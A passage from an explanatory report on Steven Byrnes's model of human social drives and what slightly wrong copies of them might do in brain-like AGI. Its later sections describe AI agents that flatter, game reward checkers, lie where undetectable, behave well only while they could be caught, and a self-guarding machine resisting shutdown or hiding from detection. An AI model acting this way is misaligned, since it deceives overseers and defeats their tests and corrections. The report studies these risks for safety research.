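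The same loss should weaken both sympathy and the wish for approval, and it seems to do so, since patients care less about people who get hurt and show less embarrassment. The model also explains why they can still recite moral rules. Knowledge of a rule is stored in the cortex and persists without reward, but the wish to follow the rule depends on reward. If helping no longer feels good and offending people no longer feels bad, a considerate husband should gradually stop wanting to be considerate.

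This predicted gradual fading is hard to check because the disease spreads at the same time. A patient who becomes colder over three years may be unlearning old desires or losing more tissue. A person with a sudden, stable injury to the same region would be a better test. If Byrnes is right, their conduct should keep getting worse for some time after the injury.

### How much the model explains

Nobody has found the circuit. Byrnes guesses that the conspecific signal is in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus, and that two groups of neurons that inhibit each other represent friend and enemy. But ordinary brain scans show little of the human hypothalamus's activity because it is small and deep. Byrnes is sure about the detectors and predictors but calls the more specific compassion circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best".

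There is some indirect support from rodents, whose hypothalamus contains neurons that control several social behaviours. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only if they are friendly towards it, which looks like an effect of the friend setting. Byrnes concedes that a simpler explanation might be enough, such as rats finding a happy squeak rewarding. The enemy setting predicts that rats would make an effort to harm a rat they dislike, but he has not found evidence that they do.

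The location of the face detector is also a problem. Byrnes's best guess is the superior colliculus, but Yu and colleagues found that its response to faces in adult macaques depends on signals passing through the visual cortex. In his model, the cortex learns from scratch, so an innate detector should work without it. He could reply that newborns use another route, or that the detector is in a neighbouring structure, which he already considers possible.

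Researchers disagree about how much is innate. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Cecilia Heyes argues against the view that people inherit special mental machinery for social rules, and thinks that culture explains more. Byrnes doesn't propose such machinery either. He thinks people follow norms largely because they want approval, but he doubts that culture alone explains this wish. He argues that young children crave admiration long before it brings them any practical benefit, that the wish appears in every culture, and that its strength varies a lot between people. If seeking approval were just a useful strategy that people learned, it should vary less, just as nearly everyone learns to scratch an itch with their fingernails. This argument is reasonable, but people who grow up in the same culture have different experiences, which could also affect how much they want approval.

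The most serious objection is that the model can fit almost anything. Someone who is unmoved by a crying child might have failed to notice the child as a person, might have low arousal, or might not pick up the child's feeling. Each explanation puts a different term of the formula near 0 but predicts the same behaviour. One reader pressed Byrnes on envy of friends, private guilt and compassion for injured enemies, and complained that he seemed to add parts to the model with each answer. On compassion for enemies, Byrnes replied that the sign can flip within a second or two, depending on which aspect of the person one is thinking about. That may be true, but it makes the friend setting very hard to test.

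Byrnes acknowledges the risk of inventing explanations after the fact. He doubts that psychological experiments could settle whether his model is right, because nobody knows what a participant is thinking at a given moment and almost any result would have several explanations. He judges the model by whether it is consistent with all of neuroscience, evolution and everyday life, and says that finding even one such hypothesis has been hard. He would rather trace the connections leading out of the brainstem's face detector, or map every connection in a mouse brain, which he thinks is possible within years.

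These conditions offer an easier test of his model than he suggests. In the model, arousal scales both sympathy and the wish for approval, so people whose bodies react weakly to meeting others should have less of both. He also predicts that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will care more about status than about others, because only strong signals such as eye contact activate their circuit. He has not tested this prediction. Researchers could measure arousal, concern for others and the wish for approval in the same people, including some with psychopathy. If a group had normal arousal and a normal wish for approval but very little concern for others, a small weight on both drives could not explain it.

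## How could a slightly wrong set of social drives fail in an artificial agent?

Byrnes studies human social drives partly because engineers may one day want to copy them into brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn and pursue goals much as a brain does. Someone would have to write its reward function. Many of the people described so far differ from most others in only some of their social reactions, yet the effects on their lives are large. A nearly correct copy of the human drives could therefore still go badly wrong.

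### Why copy human drives?

Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, imagines that a research team has built a powerful brain-like AGI that pursues its reward with no concern for people. The team asks him what reward function to use instead, and the obvious answers are dangerous. His essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) explains that such an agent looks for whatever actions earn the most reward. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any human.) If the goal is to make a person happy, the agent might drug them by force. If the agent is penalized for lying, it can learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning to be honest.

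Humans also learn from reward, but most don't behave like this, which Byrnes attributes to their social instincts. Copying these instincts would at least mean starting from a design that sometimes produces kind people. *Endogenous alignment*, an essay that endorses this kind of research, similarly argues that adults can teach a one-year-old to say "please" and not to hit only because the child's instincts make such teaching possible.

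Byrnes would not copy bloodlust or status-seeking into an artificial agent, and would probably fix its friend-or-enemy setting at "friend" so that it never enjoyed anyone's suffering. But because people in his model read others' feelings through their own, an agent that could not feel spite might fail to recognise it. He suggests that engineers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

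Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, work differently. In Byrnes's view, they get most of their abilities by learning to predict human writing, so they pick up the good and bad habits of the people who wrote it. Later stages of training do use rewards, and one reader of his essay objected that these stages now matter more than he allows. *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (Byrnes, 2026) links each stage to a typical fault. Models learn to flatter when human raters reward the answers they prefer, and models rewarded by an automatic checker may do anything that satisfies it. Byrnes's example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test.

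A reward for pleasing raters is a little like the human wish for approval, but it scores one answer at a time and does not depend on how the rater's life goes afterwards. So the failures of current models are poor evidence about what copied social drives would do.

### One act, four agents

In Byrnes's formula, an agent can go wrong in how much weight it gives another person's feeling, whether it detects the person, or whether it treats them as a friend. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an act would bring the agent 3 and make someone else feel −5, and that the agent acts if the total is above 0.

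| Agent | Calculation | Total | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended, with a weight of 1 | 3 + 1 × (−5) | −2 | Refrains |
| Weight of 0.5 | 3 + 0.5 × (−5) | +0.5 | Acts |
| Person undetected | 3 + 0 × (−5) | +3 | Acts |
| Sign flipped to "enemy" | 3 − 1 × (−5) | +8 | Acts |

All three faulty agents do the same harmful thing, but some would be harder for testers to catch than others. The agent with half the normal weight hurts someone by 5 only if it gains more than 2.5, while the intended agent would need to gain more than 5. The two behave differently only when the gain is between 2.5 and 5, so testers who offered only smaller gains would miss the fault.

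The agent that fails to detect a person would hurt them for any gain, however small, but might behave well toward everyone it does detect. The agent with the flipped sign would hurt people for nothing, and would even give up almost 5 units of its own reward to do so. Testers should notice that quickly, unless the sign flips only for certain people. *Inverted Social Reward* (Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues, 2014) describes the nearest human parallel, an "inverted" social reward linked to psychopathic traits. Fixing the setting at "friend" would prevent the flipped sign, but not the other two errors.

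### What the clinical cases suggest

The following comparisons are analogies. Nobody has built an agent with these drives, and no human condition can be explained by a single wrongly set parameter.

**Understanding without concern.** An agent that put a weight near 0 on other people's welfare would resemble a callous person who reads others well. It could work out what frightens a customer and use that fear to sell them something. It would still correctly answer a tester who asked how the customer felt or whether the sale was wrong, because both questions test only knowledge. Mentioning feelings in a test may also change the result, as the instruction to empathise did for the psychopathic offenders in Groningen. A better test would let the agent profit from someone's loss without drawing its attention to that person.

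Some callous people may have trouble recognising others as beings with minds, as well as giving weight to their interests. In a preregistered study, Rudnicki, Borowiecki and colleagues (2026) found that psychopathy was associated with worse cognitive empathy and more dehumanisation. The link with poor empathy was especially strong among people who were less sensitive to signs of agency in others. An artificial agent might not have this trouble recognising minds, since understanding people would help it achieve almost any goal.

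**Approach without wariness.** An agent with too little default caution, or one that found friendly contact too rewarding, might be as relaxed with strangers as S.M. or people with Williams syndrome. It would not mean any harm, but it could be easy to exploit. *Social drives 1* points out that if someone cares about your feelings, you can manipulate them by displaying the right ones. Suppose a stranger pretends to feel −5 because the agent won't reveal a client's address, and revealing it would make the client feel −2. The agent's drives then favor revealing the address, and favor it more strongly if the agent isn't thinking about the absent client.

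Testers could easily mistake this fault for a virtue, because most of them are honest and will give good ratings to an agent that is warm to everyone. Asking the agent to spot a suspicious message would not help much, since S.M. and people with Williams syndrome can recognise a threat without becoming wary of it. Testers would need to see what the agent does when a charming stranger asks for something it shouldn't give. The fault would also matter more in an agent than in a person. When S.M. trusts someone she shouldn't, she is usually the one who suffers, but an agent might hold thousands of other people's records.

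Infants with a weak preference for faces tended to be more callous later, perhaps because a child who looks at people less learns less from their reactions. Byrnes suggests giving an AGI detectors for faces, speech and so on, then letting it learn about feelings by watching videos and talking to people. If the detectors worked poorly for, say, people with facial paralysis or unusual speech, the agent would learn little about what those people feel. It might later be considerate towards most people but treat these people almost as objects.

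Testers who used the same kinds of faces and voices as the training data would never see the problem. Repairing the detector might not solve it. Directing S.M.'s gaze probably worked because she already knew what fear looks like, and an agent that had never learned this would have no such knowledge to recover. It might still catch up. USC's *How the brain learns to care* reports that psychologists have conditioned empathy in people through emotional rewards, but nobody knows whether late training would work as well in an agent as early training.

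An agent could lose its concern for others, as people with frontotemporal dementia do, if the signal about other people's feelings weakened after release. Suppose the weight on that signal starts at 1 and falls by 10% each month. After four months it is 0.66, and the agent in the example still refrains, because 3 − 3.28 = −0.28. After five months it is 0.59, and the agent acts, because 3 − 2.95 = +0.05, although it still has 59% of its original concern.

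A test before release would find nothing, since nothing would be wrong yet, and the agent would also do well on a later quiz about rules. Testers would have to keep repeating behavioural tests for as long as people used the agent. An engineer might try to avoid the problem by freezing the agent's values, but Byrnes thinks this is also dangerous, because the agent's ideas about the world will change until the old lessons no longer mean what they used to. If the agent instead keeps learning what is good from some source of labels, it will eventually meet situations, such as a new technology, where the labels no longer match what its designers meant. Byrnes calls this a dilemma and has no full solution.

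### What could go wrong with an accurate copy

Even a perfect copy of the human drives might fail, because a superintelligent agent would face situations no human has. Byrnes has spent the most time on three such failures. He treats forced happiness as another danger, one that sympathy creates by itself.

The agent might care about the wrong things. It could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or care so much about teddy bears that it uses resources on them. What it cares about could also change, as it does in people. Those who thought of bees as little machines sometimes begin to care about them after reading an essay, or because their friends do. Byrnes would tune the detectors to humans only, and expects that an agent that cared about humans would then treat animals well because most humans want that. But he says humans want it "when it's costless", so this plan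 offers animals little protection when treating them well requires a sacrifice.

Sympathy can also work as designed and still lead to a terrible result, because it responds to how people feel and not to what they want. Suppose an ordinary day makes someone feel +2 and a day on a powerful drug makes them feel +9. An agent with only sympathy would prefer to drug them. Byrnes imagines people strapped to tables on heroin drips, or a universe filled with whatever matter feels the most pleasure. He thinks sympathy pulls humans this way too. *Social drives 1* gives examples that include slipping a perfect antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink and the lobotomies doctors once performed. He thinks the wish for approval usually stops people, because it leads them to respect other people's preferences and to take pride in doing so.

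The wish for approval may depend on the risk of exposure, however. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. Suppose a lie would benefit him by 3 and the shame of exposure would hurt him by 100. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, the expected harm is 5 and he tells the truth. If it is 1 per cent, the expected harm is 1 and he lies. A superintelligence might think of lies that nobody could discover, so shame would not restrain it. The two adults with brain damage from infancy reasoned about morality in a similar way, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment.

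Byrnes debates this question through a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The optimist argues that people care about the opinion of a cartoon character or of Jesus, whom they can't hope to deceive or brainwash, so the drive for approval must also produce something more like pride. Byrnes also notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but hardly worries about annoying people with an honest disagreement. He concludes that some motives can persist despite a huge difference in power, but only if they develop in the right way. One unusually scrupulous man's introspection is weak evidence for this, as he partly admits.

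Byrnes also worries that one drive might crowd out the other. An agent that wanted everyone to feel bliss and also wanted to follow social norms could satisfy both desires by slowly changing the norms until people accepted bliss-inducing drugs, perhaps without ever planning to. An optimist would answer that an agent with foresight would notice the drift and dislike it. Byrnes adds that some intermediate strength of sympathy should be safe, because very strong sympathy would produce forced bliss and very weak sympathy would do nothing. That doesn't follow, because the agent might begin to push people towards bliss before its sympathy was strong enough to be useful, which would leave no setting both safe and useful. Byrnes grants that the argument isn't airtight and that nobody knows the right setting.

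His favourite plan for now is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an agent that would dislike being confused, enjoy understanding things, and come to take pride in honestly sharing what it worked out. He prefers this to teaching honesty through people's approval, because an agent can more easily learn to seem honest than to be honest. He expects the plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse. His next project is to study how differences in the strength of innate drives lead to different adult personalities. The conditions in this report are extreme examples of these differences.

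### Would vulnerability help?

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on predicting feelings and performing the right response. They think this encourages sociopathic behaviour because it ignores affect, the feeling itself. They propose making AI artificially vulnerable, so that it has something of its own to lose.

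The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, one of the group, had already outlined how this might work in a 2019 paper with Kingson Man. As Crable describes the idea in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, engineers would give a machine internal variables that represent its health and program it to keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. Damasio says an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

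The clinical evidence suggests that vulnerability alone would not make an agent care about others. People with psychopathy can be hurt too, yet the prisoners in Decety's study responded strongly only when they imagined the pain as their own. In Byrnes's formula, vulnerability adds to the agent's own outcome but doesn't change the term for other people. Damasio's proposal links the two, since harming others would disturb the machine's own balance, but that link is hard to build because programmers would still have to specify what counts as harm. A machine that guards its own health might also resist people who try to switch it off, and Crable notes that threatening an AI with shutdown could encourage it to avoid detection.

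More optimistically, *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes that simulating other people, which everyone does in conversation, already brings a weak drive to give them what they want. If so, making AI better at modelling humans would do much to make it kind. The new finding that psychopathy goes with worse cognitive empathy offers the hypothesis some support. But the callous boys who understood the chocolate story perfectly yet cared little about victims count against it, because they show that good understanding and little concern can occur together.

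An agent may not need human-like motives at all. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's principles only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets, whatever concepts or drives lie behind them. But the essay acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its principles allow. Byrnes raises a similar worry when he imagines an agent slowly changing social norms.

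### Can a chatbot have a personality disorder?

Calling an AI a sociopath is useful only if it pursues goals and will harm people to reach them. Byrnes therefore applies the term to future agents that learn from reward, not to today's language models. Crable writes that current AI agents may be sociopathic by their very nature, because they feel nothing for others and don't even fear for themselves. But a lack of feeling isn't enough to make the term useful, since, as Byrnes points out, a clod of earth feels nothing either and nobody calls it a sociopath.

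Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology at the University of Southern California, tests whether chatbots adopt the "Dark Triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). According to Crable, a little prompting is enough, and the chatbots often become darker than Lulla asked. Prompts for extreme kindness have a weaker effect and leave the chatbots roughly neutral. Lulla hopes to find early warning signs that a model is going wrong.

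This shows that the models can play such characters, which isn't surprising, since they learned from writing that is full of them. A person's score on the psychopathy checklist reflects years of behavior, whereas a chatbot can switch characters in a sentence. To show that a chatbot has a disposition, researchers would need to find the same traits across many tasks without prompting it to display them.

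Companies have also asked clinicians to assess their models. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's description of the model and its tests, includes an assessment by a clinical psychiatrist. The newsletter AI Fire reports that this took about 20 hours, in blocks of four to six hours, and that the model had a "healthy neurotic organization". In psychodynamic therapy, this roughly means a stable personality with ordinary inner conflicts.

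An interview is a weak way to detect callousness even in humans, because a charming offender can make an excellent impression. This is one reason to read a person's records as well. A chatbot has no childhood history or police record to check, and its developers have trained it to converse well. Logs of what it did when it had access to files, money or other people's accounts would be a better substitute for those records than anything it says about itself.

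### How far does the comparison go?

Byrnes warns that human drives might produce different behaviour outside human bodies and cultures, or at a different speed. A child with a weak reaction to distress still gets tired, needs food from other people and spends years among adults who praise and punish. In the American adoption study, praise from an adoptive mother seemed to offset much of the inherited risk of callousness. An artificial agent might depend on nobody and learn in weeks, mostly from recordings.

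Power matters even more, because a callous person lives among others who are about as strong and clever, and who can refuse, retaliate or call the police. Byrnes assumes that a superintelligent agent could overpower everyone, so nothing outside it would make up for a missing drive. People also have several motives that protect others. S.M., for example, lacks fear but still enjoys company, gets angry and knows what other people want. If engineers copied only the drives for sympathy and approval, an error in one would leave the agent with only the other.

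Most people with these conditions are not dangerous, and it would be wrong to treat any of them as a model of a dangerous machine. Autistic people generally respond to others' distress, and S.M. and people with Williams syndrome are more likely to be exploited than to exploit others. Frontotemporal dementia leads many people to break the law, but there is no good evidence that it makes them unusually dangerous. These cases show that social reactions can fail separately and that a failure can be hard to see from outside, but not how likely such failures are in an AI or how much harm would follow.

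Engineers could train many copies of an agent that differed only in how much weight they gave to other people's feelings, then watch how each one developed. Doctors could not do this experiment with children. But engineers could run it safely only on agents too weak to escape or deceive them. An agent that behaved well only because it might be caught would pass every such test, because it would still be weak enough to be caught.
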